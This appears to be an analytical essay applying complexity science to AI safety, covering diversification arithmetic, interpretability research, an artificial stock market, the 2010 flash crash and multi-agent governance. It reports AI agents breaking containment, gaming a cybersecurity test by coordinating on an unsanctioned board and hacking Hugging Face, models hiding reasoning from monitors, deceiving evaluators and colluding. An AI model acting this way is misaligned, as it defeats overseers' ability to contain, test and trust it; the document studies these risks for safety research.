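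In 2021 Hendrycks and Woodside were mainly concerned with people who attack AI systems or use AI to attack others. By 2026 some of the attackers were AI systems themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a summer of revelations about swarms of agents that had broken containment, often without their makers' knowledge. Cyber defence now has to protect others from AI models as well as protecting the models themselves, so it overlaps with alignment. The 2021 advice to develop only clearly defensive techniques is also hard to follow, because an AI that can find flaws to repair can usually find them for an attack too.

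### Steinhardt's advice on training

Steinhardt started from the same premise in 2023 but applied it mainly to how developers train models. He advises them to avoid giving models any gradual path towards bad behaviour. A low dose of antibiotics lets the hardiest bacteria survive and evolve resistance, whereas a large enough dose kills them all. Similarly, a model first trained under error-prone human evaluators could learn to fool them, then refine its deception as the evaluators improve. If oversight is good from the start, the model would have to change its behaviour a lot all at once to deceive successfully, and it may never learn to do so.

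Steinhardt also suggests training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, not building some kinds of system, and avoiding feedback loops in which a model rapidly improves itself. He recommends waiting until late in training to teach models to use tools, so that goals about the outside world do not become ingrained early. He also recommends deploying a variety of models that can check one another, although he notes that competition among systems with different goals could make the whole population behave worse.

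This is more specific than advice to improve safety culture, and researchers can test some of it. They could train one copy of a model under oversight that starts weak and improves, and another under strict oversight throughout, then compare how often each deceives. The experiment would provide evidence for the hypothesis, which the comparison with antibiotics only suggests. It would not answer an objection from one of Steinhardt's readers, who doubts that anyone can oversee a model well when it is far more capable than they are.

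### Does the arithmetic favour spreading effort?

Hendrycks and Woodside support diversification with a multiplicative model. Suppose a good outcome requires several things at once, such as a safety method that works, a cost that developers will accept and a laboratory careful enough to use it. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities that each requirement is met, given that the earlier ones are. One probability near zero makes success unlikely, however high the others are.

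With four factors at 0.9 and one at 0.2, the product is 0.13. Improvements have very different effects depending on where they fall:

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| Raise one strong factor from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Raise all five factors by 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Raise the weakest factor from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.26 |

The last two changes both add 0.2 in total, but adding it all to the weakest factor raises the product much more than spreading it out. If the product is *P* and a factor stands at *x*, a small improvement to that factor raises the product by *P*/*x* times as much. Improving a factor at 0.2 therefore raises the product 4.5 times as much as making the same small improvement to one at 0.9. A neglected factor normally stays roughly where it is, although Hendrycks and Woodside say that focusing on one factor amounts to setting the others to zero.

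In the model, spreading effort is better if nobody knows which factor is weakest. Picking one of the five at random and raising it by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1.0, gives 0.17 on average, compared with 0.19 from spreading. This uncertainty is common in AI safety, so the advice to diversify may be right, but it depends on not knowing the weakest factor as well as on the factors being multiplied.

Hendrycks and Woodside also recommend defence in depth, in which a catastrophe happens only if every barrier fails. This reverses the arithmetic, because an equal improvement now reduces risk more on a strong barrier than on a weak one. If four barriers each fail one time in ten and a fifth fails eight times in ten, the chance that all five fail is 0.00008. Cutting a strong barrier's failure rate from 0.10 to 0.05 halves that risk, while cutting the weak one's from 0.80 to 0.75 reduces it by only 6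 per cent. Anyone using these models first has to decide whether success needs every factor or just one working barrier.

The calculation for barriers also assumes that they fail independently. A race between companies could weaken all of them at once. If haste makes all five fail together just one time in a thousand, the total risk is more than ten times as high, and strengthening any single barrier does little to reduce it. This is a good reason to reduce competitive pressure, and it comes from ordinary reliability engineering.

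Hendrycks and Woodside also compare a research field to an investment portfolio. Investors diversify partly because they will accept a lower average return for a steadier one. Someone who cares only about the probability of catastrophe has no reason to do the same. A project with an even chance of cutting that probability by ten percentage points or not at all cuts it by five points on average, so it is better than a project that is certain to cut it by three.

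The best reply is that the thousandth researcher on a popular problem usually adds less than the first on a neglected one, and early work shows which problems deserve more. Hendrycks and Woodside give the example of the safety community, which focused so heavily on reinforcement learning that few people worked on other deep learning methods that later looked at least as promising. They also accept that individual researchers may do best to specialise. Diminishing returns are a reasonable argument for a diverse field, but the argument would also apply to research on simple systems.

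### Circularity, fatal errors and passive neurons

One of Steinhardt's readers objected that "complex systems are hard to control" is nearly circular, since people call a system complex partly because they can't work out how it behaves. Hendrycks's working definition is open to the same objection, because it requires features that nobody can, in practice, derive from the isolated parts, and he accepts that complexity can lie in our understanding rather than in the system. For example, superconductivity, in which some cold materials carry current without resistance, seemed complex until physicists explained it through pairs of electrons.

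The argument avoids circularity if it claims only that the parts of a system tend to offset an intervention when they can detect it and gain by evading it. Anyone can check both conditions without deciding whether the system is complex. Hendrycks and colleagues cite simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they detected monitoring and to behave differently once it ended.

Another problem with the advice to use trial and error is that the first serious error might be the last. Hendrycks and Woodside want developers to find failures in today's weaker systems and reduce them step by step, and they consider an improvement from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent safe well worth having. But this works only if weaker systems are a good guide to stronger ones, and Hendrycks's third lesson is a reason to doubt that. Lindsey gives a recent example. Developers monitor models partly by reading their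 written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that worked on the earlier models may therefore miss more in this one.

Steinhardt himself raises another objection, that neurons are not adaptive agents in the way that drivers and bacteria are. A training algorithm adjusts them from outside, and large language models generally stop changing when training ends. His first reply is a conjecture that groups of neurons might become agents within the network, much as a compulsion can seem to defend itself in a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder. His second reply is that a model in use belongs to a larger system of users, companies and other programs. That is true, but it makes the larger system the complex adaptive one. The network itself is more like one of Holland's classifier systems, a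 single agent built from many rules.

### Can researchers understand a network from its parts?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by finding the neurons and circuits responsible, which would be difficult if networks resist analysis into parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field should receive fewer resources. They say that compressing an advanced model's terabytes of weights into an explanation a person can hold in mind, which might fill a kilobyte, would lose the unusual cases, where accidents often happen.

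Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from interpretability research. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task, and the group performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which are designed to represent a network's activity with a small number of active features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down method called representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. They compare it to meteorology, which does not track every molecule of air.

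Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, came close to the opposite view in October 2026. The standard evidence of disorder was that single neurons seemed to have unrelated functions. A famous example in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor*, he now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape common to both. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he attributes much of the remaining disorder to the network's architecture. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

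Studies of language models followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely. In one test, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for each piece of text, though they also kept a part of the network that is always on. The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent.

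*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study carried out at Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" for two inputs that look unrelated: John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, as Hendrycks's chapter would suggest, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. His claim that individual neurons do not stand for anything specific now looks wrong for most neurons in the models tested.

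Understanding the whole network is still much harder than reading individual neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. In October, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center had estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings was understood. Even if every neuron has a short description, the full set is far too long for a person to hold in mind, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from size still holds. The argument matters less if AI agents can do the reading, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, although people then need a way to check the agents' work.

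Neurons are already useful in some safety work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also studied unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks and Hiscott count unlearning among the successes of representation engineering, but most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. A developer who checked only that the model's test scores had fallen could have missed this.

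Anthropic's interpretability team has moved partway towards Hendrycks and Hiscott's position. It used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them, but Lindsey says it now prioritises work likely to help safety within 18 months and studies models at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that written reasoning may reveal less as models improve, which makes it more urgent to inspect their internal activity. Even a laboratory with an excellent safety culture would need tools to inspect that activity.

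## Do AI agents, firms and markets together behave as a complex adaptive system?

A market fits the definition of a complex adaptive system more easily than a neural network does, because traders and companies constantly revise their behaviour in response to one another. The economist Brian Arthur, who ran the Santa Fe Institute's first research programme in 1988, built complexity economics on this fact. In *Foundations of complexity economics*, he assumes that people differ, know little about one another's plans and keep changing their strategies in response to the outcome they jointly create, which may never settle down. Conventional economists usually assume instead that people face a well-defined problem, solve it perfectly and reach an equilibrium, in which nobody has a reason to change course.

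### A stock market inside a computer

Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, argue that traders who differ from one another cannot work out a share's price by logic alone. A share is worth its next dividend plus the price it will then fetch, discounted by the interest rate. If all traders reason alike from the same information, they can repeat this step for every future period, and the price equals the discounted value of all expected dividends. At 5 per cent interest, a share that pays 5 a year for ever is worth 100. But if traders differ, each one's forecast of tomorrow's price depends on what the others will expect about the day after, and this chain of expectations never ends. Even unlimited reasoning power would not resolve it, so traders have to guess and keep the guesses that work.

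The simulated market has 25 traders, each with 100 forecasting rules. The rules resemble those in Holland's classifier systems, with a forecast in place of an action. For example, a rule might forecast a 4 per cent fall if the price has risen for three periods and is not too high relative to the dividend. Traders rely on whichever matching rules have been most accurate, and a genetic algorithm occasionally replaces the worst rules. The rules can use six signals that compare the price with the dividend and four that track recent trends. Two more signals carry no information and provide a baseline for how often rules include a signal by chance.

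Arthur and colleagues ran a slow and a fast version of the market 25 times each, for 250,000 periods:

| | Rules revised about every 1,000 periods | Rules revised about every 250 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Close to the textbook value | Temporary bubbles and crashes |
| Use of trend signals | Dwindles | Grows and persists |
| Shares traded per 10,000 periods | 2,461 | 7,784 |
| Standard deviation of returns | 2.1002 | 2.1007 |
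| Excess of extreme returns (kurtosis, 0 for a bell curve) | 0.01 | 0.34 |

In the slow market, most traders forecast something close to the textbook value, so eccentric forecasts turn out wrong and the rules behind them are discarded. In the fast market, a few traders may acquire rules that treat a rising price as a sign of further rises. If they buy together, they push the price up, and the rules survive because their buying helped make the forecast correct. Trading volume and volatility also cluster, as they do for IBM's shares.

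The two versions also differed in two other settings, but Arthur and colleagues report much the same results when they changed only the rate of revision. The bubbles were modest, since the overall spread of returns hardly changed. The model suggests that AI could make markets less stable if it lets traders revise their strategies faster. Regulators can't use it to decide how fast is too fast, because nobody knows how many days a simulated period represents.

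### Arthur's autonomous economy

Arthur (2011), in *The second economy*, describes a digital economy, mostly out of sight, in which computers do business with each other and carry out processes people used to handle. Arthur (2017), in *Where is technology taking the economy?*, argues that its main effect is to move intelligence out of workers' heads and into the "conversation among intelligent algorithms". He gives the example of a Chinese phone app that lends money to people while they shop. One algorithm recognises the customer's voice, others check bank accounts, credit history and social media, and others work out an offer, all within seconds.

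Arthur expects distributing wealth to be harder than producing it in this economy. If total US household income had been shared equally, each household would have received about $73,000, which he takes as a sign that the economy already produces enough for everyone. But people get their share mainly through jobs, and he doubts that new jobs will replace those lost to machines. He regards production as an engineering problem and distribution as a political one, and he predicts shorter working weeks and some form of basic income.

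The $73,000 figure assumes that people would produce as much if they shared the proceeds equally. The forecast about jobs rests on historical comparisons, such as the offshoring of factory work, rather than on a model like the artificial stock market. The forecast also fits poorly with Arthur's best-known work, which, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, concerns how network effects lock a market in to one dominant company. In 2017 he thought that size and an early start would bring only limited advantages, because algorithms and data tend to enter the public domain. Complexity economics is compatible with either tendency, but which one prevails matters a great deal for who gets the wealth.

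Arthur returned to AI in *What Makes Us Human* (Arthur and Chen, 2025), a conversation with Long Chen, president of the Luohan Academy, a research institute in China. Arthur compares AI to the printing press and expects its effects to take 10 to 40 years to unfold. He worries that technology has become a "player" in its own right, and urges countries to be very cautious. He also compares AI with the self-organisation of ant colonies, and looks forward to algorithms that coordinate traffic lights across cities and land aircraft.

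### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the sequence in a joint report:

1. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect shares it already owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, its algorithm sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
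2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began passing them among themselves. In one 14-second spell they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
3. Long-term investors could not absorb the rest. By 2:45 the sellers among them had sold a net 80,000 contracts, and the buyers had taken about 50,000, which was ten times as many as usual. Standing orders to buy a fund that tracks the same index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* records.
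4. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's safety system stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and the price rose, even though the original algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

The algorithm's own sales could make it sell more. Suppose that other investors trade 1,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the algorithm sells *S* contracts in one minute, it sells 9% of that minute's volume, or 0.09 × (1,000 + *k* × *S*), in the next. Its sales settle at about 99 a minute if *k* is 1, 164 if *k* is 5, and 900 if *k* is 10. Once *k* passes about 11, they keep growing until something interrupts them. The real market was far more complicated, but anyone could have calculated this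 threshold from the rule before it was used.

The cause of the crash is still disputed. In 2015 US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it by placing large sell orders he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. The trading pause did not depend on knowing who was to blame. IFM (2011), a study from a financial training institute, notes that the pause began exactly when the contract reached its low for the day. This timing is strong evidence that the pause caused the recovery, though a single recovery can't prove it.

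The pause was a direct intervention, and it worked without changing traders' culture or the competition between them. It acted on the feedback loop rather than on a particular trader, as a complexity scientist would probably have recommended. But pausing one futures contract did not prevent a second crisis that was beginning in individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a penny. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a US advisory committee later concluded that the mechanism had worked well but that a five-second pause might be too short after major news.

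AI agents share some of the features that made the crash possible. They act faster than people can supervise them, and companies increasingly connect them to one another and to the same software. Many also run on the same few models, so their failures may be correlated, as Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. But an exchange can see every order, watch the price and halt all trading at once, whereas agents spread across many companies have no common price or operator. They also communicate in ordinary language, which is harder to monitor than a price, and a capable agent may look for a way around a pause.

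### What groups of AI agents do

A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence of emergence among AI agents. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent's memory held only its own recent games, and the researchers did not tell the agents that they belonged to a group. A single name still came to dominate the population.

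Populations could favour particular names even when agents tested individually showed no preference. This is more interesting than the agreement itself, which is not very surprising in a game that rewards it. A slight tendency to prefer one name after a failed match can build up over many rounds, so testing agents one at a time would miss it. Small groups of agents that stuck to a different name could also lead the rest to adopt it. This is emergence in the ordinary sense, although the agents adapted only through what they remembered, and their underlying models did not change.

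Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, cite market simulations in which separately aligned agents came to coordinate on prices above the competitive level. Each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, but customers paid more as a result.

The largest known case outside such experiments came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the hack lasted several days and the agents coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board. Within four hours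 they had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. About 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

The board worked rather like an ant trail, since one agent's discovery became available to all the others. But that 58 per cent joined does not show how much the agents influenced one another, because many agents from one developer might have made the same choice alone, given the same information. If they did influence one another, safety tests need to examine groups, whereas if they would have made the same choice alone, a good test of a single agent could have given warning. Either way, a direct remedy was to make sure that supposedly isolated agents had no way to communicate. The evidence should also be treated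 with caution, because about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were fake.

### Rules that can keep up

Kolt and colleagues draw three recommendations from complexity theory. Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, revise their rules as conditions change, and require less evidence of danger before acting when a risk could spread quickly. Kolt and colleagues also criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of "reasonably foreseeable" harm, since cascades are often hard to foresee.

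Kolt and colleagues draw their case for early action from epidemics. A lockdown does the most good before anyone knows how serious the disease is, and much less once the disease is widespread. They argue that delay can multiply the harm, while the cost of precautions usually just adds up. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit a week, and conclusive evidence will take ten weeks to arrive. If a harm of 1 unit doubles every week, it reaches 1,024 by then, so the precaution is worth its cost of 10 even if there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the danger is real. If the harm doubles every five weeks, it reaches only 4, and the precaution costs more than it saves even if the danger is certain. The argument is sound, but it depends on a growth rate that someone has to estimate. Kolt and colleagues leave setting thresholds for particular cases to future work.

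Adaptive rules raise a similar problem. Kolt and colleagues compare four governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union, and find that none specifies what information should lead to a change. They think this flexibility may be an advantage, because rules that try to cover every contingency tend to fail. But a rule that can change won't necessarily change in response to evidence. One of their examples, the US executive order on AI of October 2023, counts as adaptable because a president can revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025.

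*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes institutions to govern the agents themselves. A "governance graph" would set out who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions carry penalties and how reviewers handle the evidence. It is meant to make good behaviour the most rewarding option. A companion paper applies the idea to collusion in a Cournot market, where companies choose how much to produce.

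To deter collusion, a fine must remove the profit companies gain from it. Suppose two companies have no costs, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each chooses its most profitable output given the other's, each makes 33.3 units and earns about 1,111. If they collude and make 25 units each, each earns 1,250. The fine must therefore cost each company at least 139 on average. If monitors catch one case in four, it must be at least 556. However, it is hard to know how often monitors succeed. Bisconti and colleagues warn that AI supervisors may share the biases of the agents they watch, or collude with one another.

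Some of this thinking has reached the wider field. In May 2026 scientists, AI companies and government safety institutes met in Singapore to update a shared list of research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They made society's resilience to failures and misuse a priority in its own right because efforts to prevent harm had proved insufficient. They also listed ten principles for managing AI agents, including stability when many agents interact and being able to interrupt them. Most of the others, such as giving an agent only the access its task needs, are familiar from computer security. The group considered work on multi-agent systems less mature, and noted that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

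### Lists and measurements

Many papers list the properties of complex systems, find an example of each in AI and then make recommendations. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) criticizes how often complexity is used as a "rhetorical label", but it also describes nonlinearity, emergence and feedback in AI governance without measuring any of them. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) argues that lessons from research on student dropout apply to AI because both systems have the same five properties, though it acknowledges that comparable data on AI governance are largely missing.

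The artificial stock market shows why a shared list of properties is not enough. Its slow and fast versions both contain adaptive traders whose forecasts feed back into the price, so they would score the same on most such lists. They differ in the rate at which traders revise their rules. The slow version settles close to the textbook price, while the fast one produces bubbles. A regulator who knew only the list could not tell which version was prone to bubbles.

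The lists do help researchers decide what to measure in a field that is only a few years old. Paz wants regulators to simulate how companies would respond to a rule before adopting it, which is a reasonable use for models like Arthur's. Bisconti and colleagues call their taxonomy of risks conceptual and preliminary, but they propose quantities that experiments could record, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents in a group and the share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour. Such measurements make the approach testable, but they don't yet answer the criticism that it has predicted little. In the Hugging Face incident, 58 per cent of the agents adopted a risky behaviour, a figure that nobody derived in advance from how the agents were connected.
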